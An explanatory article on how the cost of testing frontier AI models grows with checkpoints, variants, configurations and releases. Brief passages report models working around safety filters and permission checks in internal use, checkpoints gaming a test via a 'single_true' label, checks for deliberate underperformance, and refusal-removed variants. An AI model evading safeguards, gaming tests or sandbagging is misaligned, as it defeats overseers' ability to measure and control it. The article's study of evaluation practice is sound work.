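# The cost of evaluating every checkpoint, variant and release of a frontier AI model

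## Checkpoints, variants, configurations and releases

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what such systems can do at a given time. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both from the second half of 2026. Researchers evaluate a model by giving it questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* distinguishes between tests of capabilities such as hacking, tests for bad behaviour such as lying, and checks on a company's safety protocols. Developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model and what protections to put around it.

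A single product name covers many versions of a model. Developers save copies of the model during training and alter some of them for special purposes, and the same copy can behave quite differently depending on the software and settings around it. A version is any combination of saved copy, alterations, software and settings that someone tests or releases separately. Testing takes money, computing time, expert hours and calendar time, all of which increase with the number of versions.

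### From pretraining to the first update

Heron is an invented model made up of weights, many billions of numbers that together determine what text it produces in reply to a given input. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the developer uses an enormous body of text to adjust them step by step, so that Heron gets better at predicting how each passage continues. Over the months this takes, the developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, partly as insurance against hardware failure and partly to track progress.

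After pretraining, Heron can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so post-training follows. The developer first trains it on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which Heron attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever earned a high score. Heron also learns to decline dangerous requests during post-training. Real models are trained in the same order. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes pretraining, then post-training and fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) that aim to make the model an assistant with the values Anthropic wants.

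The developer's biologists now want to know whether Heron could help someone make a pathogen, but the latest checkpoint refuses most of their questions, so they train a copy to stop refusing. That copy is a variant of Heron. Another team makes a second variant by storing the weights at lower numerical precision, so that Heron can run on fewer chips.

Meanwhile, the product teams create configurations, which are ways of setting up Heron for a product without changing its weights. In the chat app, Heron gets a system prompt (standing instructions it reads before the user's first message), a filter that blocks dangerous content, and a modest budget of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. In the coding product, it gets a large token budget, a high setting for reasoning effort, and a harness, which is the software that lets a model use tools and take many steps on a task.

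By this time the developer has picked a launch candidate, the checkpoint it expects to ship. Testers find a trick that gets past its refusals, so the developer trains for another week, and a newer checkpoint becomes the launch candidate. Heron 1 goes on sale in both products in March. In May the developer finishes a little more reinforcement learning and swaps in the new weights without changing the name. Customers are then using a version that did not exist when the testers did their work.

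### Where one unit ends and the next begins

A checkpoint, which Anthropic calls a "snapshot", is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment of training. Not every checkpoint is a version, since a developer may save hundreds that nobody ever tests. A checkpoint is a point along the training run that ends in the product, while a variant branches off from that run. Another week of reinforcement learning therefore gives Heron a new checkpoint, but a week of training it not to refuse gives a variant, even though both change the weights by similar means.

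A variant is the model a developer gets by changing a checkpoint further, through fine-tuning, compression or the removal of its trained refusals. Refusals are stored in the weights, so removing them changes the model, although people sometimes describe the result as the same model with its safety switched off. Developers call this safeguards-removed variant "helpful-only", while SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, calls it "railfree" in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

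One result in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows why it is useful to test a variant that doesn't refuse. Astra scored 63.33% on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory know-how, against an expert baseline of 80%. But it refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal and evasive answer as a success, the score rose to 90.00%. The ordinary model could therefore be well below the experts or above them, depending on how it would have answered the questions it refused or evaded. A variant that answers them should narrow that range, although it is a different model and may have weaknesses of its own.

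A configuration is the set of settings around fixed weights: reasoning effort, token budget, tools, harness, system prompt and content filters. With ten times the token budget, Heron may finish a task it failed before and so look like a better model, but it is a new configuration of the same model because its weights have not changed. Configurations of one model can also have different product names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations with identical weights. Fable, for the general public, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these for organisations and individuals that Anthropic has vetted.

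Settings can change a result substantially. OpenAI tested several models on simulated office and browser work that gave them many chances to make an unauthorised purchase or leak data, with and without a written policy on when to stop and ask the user. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a bad outcome in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports 3.4% without the policy and 3.0% with it. A score therefore applies to a specific combination of weights and settings, and the effect of a setting on one model is a poor guide to its effect on the next.

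A release is the act of making one or more versions available to people outside the developer under a product name. Heron's unannounced update in May counts as a release because users received weights they did not have before, even though the name stayed the same. Real products can also change under the same name. OpenAI warns that when it compares Astra with models it launched earlier, the scores may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the values it published at launch. A new name can also be introduced without a new model. In late September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card on "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. One release can also put several models into several products. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced two models together for ChatGPT Work, the coding product Codex and the API, through which other companies'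 software calls a model.

### What the tests consume

Fixed question sets take people a good deal of work to build, but running them takes mostly computing time. For one set on failed laboratory procedures, scientists with PhDs wrote up 52 protocols they had used themselves and three questions on each, and 12 more experts took the test to provide a human baseline. Software can now ask any version of the model the 156 questions and score the answers with almost no human involvement, which makes question sets the natural evaluation to rerun when the weights change.

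Agentic tasks require long runs with tools, in which the model issues commands inside a harness, reads the results and tries again. ExploitBench, one of the cybersecurity tests that OpenAI ran on Astra, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description, the patch that fixed the problem and a set of debugging tools. It then has to progress from reaching the faulty code to running code of its choice on the machine, and a grader checks for 16 intermediate and final achievements. OpenAI scores five attempts per flaw, so testing one version at one reasoning effort takes 205 runs. The steps of a run have to happen in order, so agentic tests take calendar time as well as computing time, and someone has to keep the simulated environments working.

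Expert probing takes up people's time. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired five biologists with specialists in the use of language models and gave them 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Independent experts graded the plans. In a separate exercise, specialists in chemical and biological defence tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated its contribution from 0 to 4. Two of the chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a 0. With so few people and such varied ratings, a small change between versions would be hard to detect even if a developer could repeat the exercise each time.

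The kind of test also affects which version gets tested. Most participants in Anthropic's expert exercises worked with an earlier helpful-only checkpoint, whereas the automated tests on novel biological weapons ran on the final one. Anthropic used a helpful-only model because refusals lowered the scores. It presumably used an earlier checkpoint because experts have to be booked and briefed before the final weights are ready.

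### Who tests, and when

Developers do most of the testing. Government bodies, above all the UK AI Security Institute, test some models before release. For Claude Opus 5, the institute ran exercises on simulated computer networks and looked at the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. Independent evaluators do the rest, including SecureBio in biology; the nonprofit METR, which examined Mythos 5.1 for its ability to automate AI research; and Irregular, which tested Astra's hacking skills.

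Anthropic says that it generally evaluates multiple snapshots during training, then judges a model's risk from both the launch candidate and the trend that led up to it. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes an example from an older Anthropic card, in which another Claude model graded a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot and a helpful-only one. Testing during training can also reveal flaws in an evaluation. OpenAI retired one on protein binding partly because some interim checkpoints had inferred the number of correct answers to each question from a label in the test software that contained the phrase "single_true".

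Next, the developer's own staff start to use the model, often well before the public does. For Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that the model had to go through before it could be used more widely as a coding agent inside the company, and it restricted the model's use at first. Internal use also produces evidence. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks. These cases and a still rarer kind of violation together made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

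Outside testers mostly start work in the weeks before release. SecureBio asks developers for checkpoints as close as possible to the configuration they will ship, and also for checkpoints without safety filters or safety fine-tuning, so that it can see what the model could do if someone got past the safeguards. Its work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that the system can change during testing. On 26 October 2026, SecureBio got access to several versions of one underlying checkpoint. It calls them all variants, although the one with only the biological content filters off is strictly a configuration. That version rarely refused to help with a benchmark on evading the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated launch-candidate configurations on 6 November. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI provided an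 updated version that refused every request on the task. The final report followed on 13 November and the public release on 17 November.

Versions with the full production safeguards had refused the task throughout, so a tester with access only to those would have missed the weakness. The episode also fits the process that Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR, in which a model is tested, fixed and tested again before a decision on release. Each fix produces a version that the earlier tests did not cover. The developer's own policies and, in some places, the law determine how much of the testing it must then repeat.

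Testing continues after release in the form of monitoring. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, looking for misaligned behaviour, and says this takes significant computing power. Monitoring shows how a version behaves with real users. The results come too late to inform the decision to release that version, but they can shape the tests for the next one.

Most of what the public learns about checkpoints, variants and configurations comes from system cards, the reports developers publish on the testing of released models. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, from catastrophic risks to ordinary capabilities. Anthropic also publishes a companion risk report, on a separate schedule, that assesses all of its models together. NPR found that system cards can give little detail on how the developer reached its results.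 The most useful lines for counting versions are often those that state which snapshot the developer tested and with which safeguards. In Anthropic's cards, results are for the final snapshot unless the text specifies another.

A system card can cover more than one model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers both Astra and Sol. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and had revised it three times by the end of that month. The revisions included corrected health scores, because OpenAI had run those evaluations with the wrong configuration, and an appendix for two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

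## How evaluation cost grows with the number of versions

### The terms of the formula

The price of testing a model depends on how many versions the tester covers and how much testing each one gets. In money, it comes to:

**total cost = one-time set-up + the sum over tested versions of (tasks × repeats × price per attempt + expert hours × hourly rate)**

Most tasks come in benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a scoring rule. Evaluating a version on several benchmarks means calculating tasks × repeats × price separately for each.

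A tester does the set-up work once, however many versions follow. This work includes writing the tasks, building simulated environments and measuring how well people do on them. Some of the best public figures come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which compares AI agents on nine benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* estimates that getting a single existing benchmark to run could take a person-week before the team built shared software for the job. A 40-hour week of set-up comes to 20 minutes per version for a tester who examines 120 versions, compared with the full 40 hours for a tester who examines only one.

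Set-up sometimes has to be redone. When OpenAI removed one option from its API, several of the leaderboard's harnesses stopped working. The team also found, only after paying for the runs, that a harness for a customer-service benchmark contained some of the benchmark's own examples, which invalidated the results. The cost of a set-up mistake therefore grows with the number of versions, since every version tested with the faulty harness needs testing again.

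The price per attempt is mostly the cost of the model's tokens. SWE-bench Verified Mini, one of the leaderboard's benchmarks, has 50 real software problems. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives a median price of $3.26 per problem, so attempting each one once costs $163. Grading can add to the bill. In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives a price of about $400 per paper for the agent and $66 for the model that grades the attempt. One attempt at all 20 papers therefore costs about $9,300, not including rent for GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing.

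Repeats matter because an agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. The same article cites a customer-service benchmark on which success can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed on all eight runs. Repeats multiply the whole automated part of the bill. For *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a paper on how to score repeated attempts, researchers ran each of 20 models 80 times on four sets of 30 competition maths questions. This took 7,445 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU working for an hour. Running the questions once would have taken about 93.

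Expert hours are the hardest term to reduce. Anthropic's crop-disease exercise took five biologists 16 hours each, or 80 hours for one version, not counting the language-model specialists who worked with them. Repeating it for 120 versions would take 9,600 biologist-hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. Developers can run a question set on every version but have to choose one or two versions for an exercise like this, so the sum in the formula covers many versions for some tests and very few for others.

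### When the counts multiply and when they add

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from the previous section, has 10 checkpoints, makes 3 variants of each (counting the ordinary model as one) and runs every variant in 4 configurations. A full grid, which has a result for every combination, would cover 10 × 3 × 4 = 120 versions.

The numbers of checkpoints, variants and configurations add rather than multiply only if the developer picks one version as a baseline and changes one thing at a time. With 10 checkpoints, 3 variants and 4 configurations, the developer would then evaluate 15 versions: the baseline, 9 other checkpoints, 2 other variants and 3 other configurations. An eleventh checkpoint would add one version to this plan, compared with 12 in the full grid of combinations.

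Changing one thing at a time works well if each change has roughly the same effect everywhere. If a larger token budget raises every checkpoint's score by five points, the developer can measure that gain once. But a change's effect often depends on what it is combined with. On a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with one browser harness and OpenAI's models with another, so a tester who chose the best harness using one company's model would have chosen badly for the other's. Similarly, OpenAI's written policy on when to stop and ask the user helped GPT-5.6 Sol far more than GPT-6 Astra. Both examples compare different models. Two checkpoints from the last week of one training run should resemble each other more, and an ordinary model and its safeguards-removed variant perhaps less.

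A developer can also test every combination of only the factors it expects to interact. Testing all 12 combinations of variant and configuration on Heron's final checkpoint, plus the nine earlier checkpoints in a single form, makes 21 versions. Real collections of results tend to be less regular than any of these plans. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed the leaderboard's data after it had grown to 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 harnesses, but only 9 of the models had results on every benchmark. Many combinations were missing because agent evaluations are expensive. The results still overlapped enough for the researchers to partly separate the effect of the model from those of the harness and the benchmark.

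### A worked example

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by 9 models on 9 benchmarks, an average of about $494 for each of the 81 pairs of model and benchmark. The table applies this price to Heron's versions and leaves out set-up and expert hours.

| Plan | Version-benchmark pairs | Cost in money |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid: 120 versions on 9 benchmarks, 8 repeats | 1,080, each run 8 times | about $4.3 million |
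| Full grid, run once | 1,080 | about $533,000 |
| Screening: 120 versions on 1 benchmark, then 3 versions on the other 8 | 144 | about $71,000 |
| One change at a time: 15 versions on 9 benchmarks | 135 | about $67,000 |

The screening plan runs all 120 versions on one benchmark, then runs only the three variants of the final checkpoint, in a single configuration, on the other eight. This costs less than a seventh as much as the full grid and tests every version at least once. Changing one thing at a time would cost nearly the same but leave 105 versions untested.

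The plan saves money by running only one benchmark on most versions. If that benchmark tests coding, evaluators won't learn that the sixth checkpoint was unusually good at deceiving graders, or that the final model becomes much better at web tasks with a larger token budget. The second gap is more worrying because customers will use the final checkpoint in all four configurations, and eight of the nine benchmarks will have covered only one of them. A version can also pass the screening by luck, since it gets only one attempt per task.

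The $494 average is high for a single version because Kapoor and colleagues ran some of their nine models at two levels of reasoning effort and, on some benchmarks, in two harnesses. Ndzomga counts each of these runs separately and gets about $46,000 for 242 runs, or $190 a run, which would lower the cost of the full grid to about $205,000. But prices vary enormously, and powerful models can cost far more than the average. The median prices on the seven benchmarks in Ndzomga's cost table add up to $790 for one version, and the highest prices add up to $7,630. For 120 versions, the totals would be about $95,000 and $916,000. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1, then one of the most expensive models, on the website tasks because they expected that run to cost about $20,000.

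The choice of screening benchmark matters just as much. The cheapest benchmark on the leaderboard averaged $13 per evaluation and the most expensive over $450, so screening Heron's 120 versions would cost around $1,600 with the first and at least $54,000 with the second. All of these are retail prices for 2025 models. A developer pays for its own chips and electricity instead of the list price, so it should pay less for the same runs. Prices also change quickly. OpenAI, for example, cut the price of o3 by 80% after release.

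A tester can also save money by using fewer tasks. Ndzomga kept only tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had solved, reasoning that tasks nearly every agent passes or fails do little to distinguish them. This removed 44–70% of the tasks and largely preserved the ranking of agents. If the remaining tasks cost the average amount, the price of Heron's full grid would fall to between $160,000 and $299,000. Question sets can shrink much further. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites work that cut the computing needed for a large collection of question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping almost the same ranking.

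Testing on a reduced set of tasks preserves the ranking of agents better than their scores. When Ndzomga used a reduced set to predict full scores, the predictions explained up to 90% of the variation between agents in the easiest test, but only 65% when the agents used a harness that was not used to choose the tasks. A reduced set is therefore a reasonable way to pick the best of ten checkpoints, but a weaker basis for deciding whether a model has crossed a fixed danger threshold, because that depends on the score itself.

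### Evaluation as a share of computing time

For a large model, even the expensive plans cost little compared with training. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that training a frontier language model costs $50–100 million and calls evaluation a "rounding error" by comparison. Heron's full grid would add about 0.5–1% to that cost, and eight repeats would raise the addition to 4–9%.

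Measurements of evaluation's share of computing at frontier developers are hard to find, but a few laboratories have published detailed records. The best-known, *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu et al., 2024), covers six months of work in 2023 at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which was training models with between 7 billion and more than 123 billion weights. In one of its two clusters, evaluation made up 92.9% of jobs but used only 0.8% of GPU time, while pretraining made up 3.2% of jobs and used 94.0%. Evaluation used so little GPU time because each test was short, even though the laboratory tested every pretraining checkpoint on around 60 datasets. Models now reason at length before answering and work as agents for hours, so 0.8% is probably too low for a similar laboratory today.

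*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2, a nonprofit institute that publishes its models with their data and training records, built a model with 32 billion weights. The work took about 56 days on up to 1,024 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million to rent. The paper calls the share of computing used for post-training and repeated checkpoint evaluation "non-trivial" but gives no percentage. Evaluation took a larger share during post-training than before it, partly because reasoning models write long answers.

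The French laboratory Kyutai gave researchers the logs of 3,534 training runs from its work on Moshi, a speech model with 7 billion weights. From these, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, calculated that periodic evaluation during training used 7.2% of the project's computing, and simpler checks on held-back data another 2.8%. Together they took more than 35 GPU-years. About a quarter of the evaluation share went to producing samples for people to judge. The final training runs used less than 4% of the computing, so by these figures Kyutai used more computing to evaluate models during development than to train the ones it released. The researchers question whether all of that evaluation was necessary.

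Moshi also shows that a percentage means little unless you know what it is a percentage of. For the whole Olmo 3 family, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives about 1.49 million GPU-hours for the final training runs and 6.85 million for development. The same amount of testing would be more than five times as large a percentage of the final runs alone as of the two combined. Older accounts often don't report evaluation separately. *BLOOM* (2022), which describes a 176-billion-parameter model, attributes 37% of the project's carbon emissions to the final training run and groups intermediate training and evaluation together in the rest.

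When models are small and training is short, evaluation can cost as much as training or more. Four papers report both costs. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) covers a coding model with 7 billion weights, which answered every test question 16 or 32 times. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026) compares ways of training small language models. Its training and evaluation totals cover somewhat different kinds of work, so the ratio between them is rough. *RoboSeed* (2026) describes a robot-control model tested in simulation. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) covers small add-ons that help a language model describe its own internal workings.

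| Project | Training, GPU-hours | Evaluation, GPU-hours | Evaluation relative to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* | 960 | 48 for one checkpoint | 5% |
| *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* | 278 | 78 | 28% |
| *RoboSeed* | 262, without pretraining | 135 | 52% |
| *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* | 50–80 | 136 | 170–270% |

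Testing one checkpoint of the coding model took 5% as long as training it, so testing 20 checkpoints in the same way would take as long as training did. Evaluation can likewise exceed even pretraining for the Pythia models, which have 2,464 published checkpoints. The add-ons had a high ratio of evaluation to training for a different reason. Training an add-on changes very few weights, but testing it requires running the whole language model, which had up to 72 billion weights.

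The add-ons are the closest parallel to the variants of a frontier model. Removing Heron's refusals might take a few days of fine-tuning, a tiny fraction of what pretraining took. The variant is as large as the original, so it costs as much to run through a benchmark. A developer can therefore create versions much more cheaply than it can test them, even when its whole evaluation budget is small compared with the cost of pretraining.

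### How a small share of compute can delay a release

Computing time adds up over all the tests, while calendar time depends on the longest chain of steps that must run in order. Kapoor and colleagues report that an agent benchmark can take weeks if the tasks run one after another, and that spreading them over hundreds of virtual machines cut this to hours. The number of attempts stayed the same, and so did the total spent on the model's tokens.

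But extra machines can't shorten a single attempt. In MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 machine-learning competitions, an agent gets 24 hours per competition, so one pass takes a day even with 75 GPUs. Some tests also depend on the results of others. Heron's developer can't choose a checkpoint for full assessment until the screening tests are finished, and if it makes a fix after that assessment, it has to start the sequence again.

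Evaluation can also delay training. In one stage of Olmo 3's post-training, Ettinger and colleagues at Ai2 trained four candidates in parallel for 36 hours. They then spent about 12 hours, a quarter of the stage's two days, on evaluation, merging models and confirming the checkpoint. The next stage starts from the chosen checkpoint, so those hours lengthened the schedule.

Hu and colleagues found that evaluation jobs at the Shanghai laboratory waited in the queue longer than any other kind, even though they were the shortest and needed the fewest GPUs. The laboratory reserved most of its GPUs for pretraining and ran evaluations at low priority on the rest, often with dozens submitted at once. Once evaluations started, their GPUs were busy only about half the time. In one coding test, loading the model and preparing the data took 29.5% of the run, and checking whether the model's programs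 worked took another 19.0% while the GPU was idle. *SAKURAONE* (2026) shows a similar pattern in a different cluster. Large training jobs there kept their GPUs almost fully occupied, while small jobs, which included evaluation, spent most of their time at low GPU use because CPUs or data transfer slowed them down.

Hu and colleagues reduced the delay by loading the model once per machine, moving the scoring to ordinary processors and dividing the datasets more evenly. A set of 63 tests then ran 1.3 times as fast on one machine and 1.8 times as fast on four. Evaluation used less than 1% of GPU time in the larger cluster, so these changes could save little computing, but they let developers find out sooner whether a checkpoint was any good.

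People are the remaining constraint, because someone has to investigate surprising results and decide whether a failure came from the model or from the test. Software can do part of this. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search their transcripts and found the harness that contained the benchmark's own examples, but they still checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand.

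## Testing checkpoints during a training run

Slow test results do the most harm during training, because the run continues while the developer waits for them. Heron's developer has two reasons to test checkpoints before the run ends. The first is to correct the run. If a change in the training data has made Heron worse at coding, the developer can adjust the data and go back to a checkpoint from before the decline. The second is to find out early enough to tighten security and prepare safeguards if Heron is becoming good at hacking or learning to deceive graders.

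### Steering the run and watching for danger

To steer a training run, the developer needs to know whether Tuesday's checkpoint is better than Monday's, or whether one mixture of training data works better than another. A test that scores every checkpoint five points too low still works for these comparisons, since the differences stay the same. Speed matters much more than this kind of constant error, because if a fault appears just after a test, the developer loses all the training done until the next test's results arrive. More frequent testing reduces the loss, until neighbouring checkpoints become too similar for the test to distinguish.

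When checkpoint tests are used for early warning, a score five points too low could hide how close the model is to a danger threshold. The tests also have to measure the dangerous skill directly, and testers have to try hard to bring it out, usually by giving the model tools, fine-tuning it and allowing long runs.

The right spacing between tests depends on how fast the skill grows. Suppose that Heron's developer wants an alarm at 40% on a hacking test and needs protections in place at 60%. If the score rises by two points a day, it takes ten days to go from one level to the other. If the test takes three days, the developer has to send a checkpoint for testing at least every seven days, because the score may pass 40% just after the previous checkpoint. The protections would still have to be ready in advance, because in the worst case the result would arrive just as the score reached 60%.

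The calculation assumes steady growth, but scores sometimes jump. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 13 billion weights and tracked its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. The score rose suddenly after about 800 billion tokens of training. Extrapolating from earlier checkpoints would have given the developer little warning of this jump.

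### Pythia's 2,464 checkpoints

*Pythia* (2023) presents 16 language models from the research group EleutherAI, with 70 million to 12 billion weights. EleutherAI trained each of eight model sizes twice, once on a large text collection and once on a copy without near-duplicates. It saved each model before training, at ten points early in the run, and then after every 1,000 training steps (about 2.1 billion tokens). This makes 154 checkpoints per model and 2,464 in total.

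Such close spacing helps researchers find when a behaviour first appears. In the Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion weights, accuracy on some tasks depended on how often the relevant terms occurred in the training data, but only after step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training. Some of the BLOOM models had just eight public checkpoints at the time. If these were evenly spaced, a tester could date such a change only to within about an eighth of the run.

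*Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) warns that evaluating checkpoints may cost more than pretraining, citing the Pythia models. It reports that HELM, a broad collection of question sets, can take more than 4,000 GPU-hours or $10,000 for a single model. At that rate, running HELM on every Pythia checkpoint would take nearly 10 million GPU-hours or cost about $25 million. The real figure would be much lower because the Pythia models are small, a saving that wouldn't apply to a frontier model.

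### Asking fewer questions

HELM's core consists of about 65,000 questions in 16 groups called scenarios. Perlitz and colleagues took the results of 37 models and simulated other versions of the benchmark by drawing questions or whole scenarios at random 1,000 times. A tenth of the questions in each scenario gave nearly the same ranking as the full set, and even one question in 400 was enough to sort the models into the same small groups. Removing whole scenarios changed the ranking far more.

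This result is evidence against the screening plan for Heron in the previous section, which ran most of the 120 versions on a single benchmark. Using a few questions from each of nine benchmarks should assess each version better for the same money, at least if the benchmarks are question sets. Agentic benchmarks are harder to sample from because some have only a few dozen tasks.

Perlitz and colleagues used their findings to design Flash-HELM, which places a new model in the ranking with a small number of questions and uses more compute only for models near the top. It reduces compute by a factor of up to 200 and changes the ranking only slightly.

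But models next to each other on HELM often swapped places in the simulations even with all 65,000 questions. For models two places apart, a quarter of the questions was enough to keep the average error below 5%, and for models much further apart, a hundredth was enough. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run are about as similar as two models can be, so Flash-HELM should be better at comparing distant checkpoints than at daily monitoring. It also produces a rank among other models, which a developer can't use to determine whether Heron has reached a danger threshold.

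Scores vary more by chance on some benchmarks than on others. Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights, and saved 21 checkpoints of each. On HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions about how everyday situations continue, the standard deviation between the ten models was 0.21 percentage points, and scores rose almost continuously during training. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the standard deviation was 1.11 points. The margin of error from having so few problems was larger, about 4 points either way.

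For a test with N questions and a score of s, that margin is:

**margin of error = 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / N)**

Tests of dangerous capabilities can be even smaller than HumanEval. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33% on 60 questions about laboratory know-how, and the formula gives a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Part of this uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, and that part shrinks when two checkpoints are compared on the same questions. A developer can therefore be fairly sure that one checkpoint is better than another without knowing whether either has crossed a threshold.

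One cheap way to reduce the noise is to record how much probability a checkpoint gives to the correct answer, instead of only whether it gets the question right. On HumanEval, this raised the ratio of the average score to its standard deviation from about 7 to 124. It also made progress during training look steadier on most benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the ratio improved too, but progress looked less steady than it did with plain accuracy.

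A developer can also choose the questions more carefully. tinyBenchmarks (Polo et al., 2024) reduces each benchmark to about 100 questions, chosen using records of which questions earlier models got right. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman et al., 2025) used scores from tinyBenchmarks and from 100 randomly drawn questions to predict how checkpoints would rank on a related benchmark. The predictions were off by an average of 9.8 places with tinyBenchmarks and 16.9 with random questions.

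tinyBenchmarks did worse at following a single run. To measure how much a score jumps around, Hofmann and colleagues add up every rise and fall between checkpoints and divide the total by the net change over the run. A smooth climb gives a value of about 1. Random questions gave 19.8 and tinyBenchmarks gave 30.5. A developer who used tinyBenchmarks to decide whether Tuesday's checkpoint was better than Monday's would be wrong more often than with a random sample.

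### Matching the questions to the checkpoint

The best questions for an early checkpoint are too easy for a late one. Fluid Benchmarking, the method that Hofmann and colleagues propose, therefore selects different questions for each checkpoint, much as some computerised exams do for students. It gives every question a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model with ability θ answers correctly with probability:

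**p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))**

The answer provides a² × p × (1 − p) units of information about θ. For a question with *a* = 1 whose difficulty matches the checkpoint's ability, p is 0.5 and the answer provides 0.25 units. If the checkpoint's ability is three points above the difficulty, p rises to 0.95 and the information falls to 0.045 units. The developer would need five or six of these easier questions to learn as much as from one that matches.

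Hofmann and colleagues first estimated *a* and *b* for every question from the results of 102 earlier models. Each checkpoint starts with the same question. After every answer, the software updates its estimate of θ and picks the unused question that would provide the most information at that level. It stops after a fixed number of questions or once the estimate is precise enough. In one training run, reaching the same precision took about 20 questions at the start and more than 80 midway through.

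Hofmann and colleagues tested six models on six benchmarks, with 61 to 94 checkpoints per model. Fluid Benchmarking had a jumpiness of 6.5 with only 50 questions per benchmark, compared with 10.2 for 500 random questions, and it predicted ranks slightly better. It also largely avoided questions with wrong answer keys, because these tend to have low discrimination. In 100-question tests on MMLU, it selected an average of 0.01 faulty questions, compared with 0.75 for random selection.

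The main weakness of Fluid Benchmarking is that it can't estimate the difficulty of questions that none of the earlier models could answer, so all such questions get the same maximum difficulty. A frontier model may be more capable than every model in the records during the last part of its training, and the method can't tell those checkpoints apart. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regularly updating the records with results from newer models. That is easier for a public benchmark than for a confidential test of weapons knowledge, which a developer may have run on only a handful of models.

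### Replacing written answers with multiple choice

Changing the form of the test can also save computation. A model has to run once for every token it writes. If the tester instead supplies four finished answers and measures to which one the model assigns the highest probability, four runs are enough, however long the answers are. *From Understanding to Generation* (Hangya, Küch and Gold, 2025) converted four written tests into multiple choice this way. The wrong options were taken from other questions, written by a language model to be plausible, or, for programming, made from code with small bugs.

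They then compared the two forms at several points in the training of eight models with up to 7 billion weights. The conversion made the four tests more than 35 times faster on average. Most of that came from HumanEval, where the time fell from almost two hours to less than a minute, while the time for GSM8K only halved. On average across three Pythia models, running all four tests on one checkpoint took 23 minutes instead of 232. Within a training run, the correlation between written and multiple-choice scores was about 0.86 for general knowledge, reading and programming, and 0.71 for the maths problems.

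The maths result shows how the shortcut can fail as an early warning. Multiple-choice scores on GSM8K rose quickly and then slowed, so a developer relying on them would have missed a sudden late improvement in the models' written answers. Hangya and colleagues suspect that the wrong options were too easy to rule out.

Madaan and colleagues found a case where changing the form of a test helped. In the standard version of MMLU, the model sees four options and picks a letter. After 210 billion tokens, their 7-billion-weight models still scored about 26%, barely better than guessing. When the researchers instead measured the probability the models assigned to the text of each option, the same models scored 37%, and the score had risen steadily throughout training. Across 70 models, scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.92, so the second version can show progress long before the standard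 one does. But Meta's Llama 3 70B got 78.7% on the standard version and 60.6% on the other, so a danger threshold set for one version would be wrong for the other.

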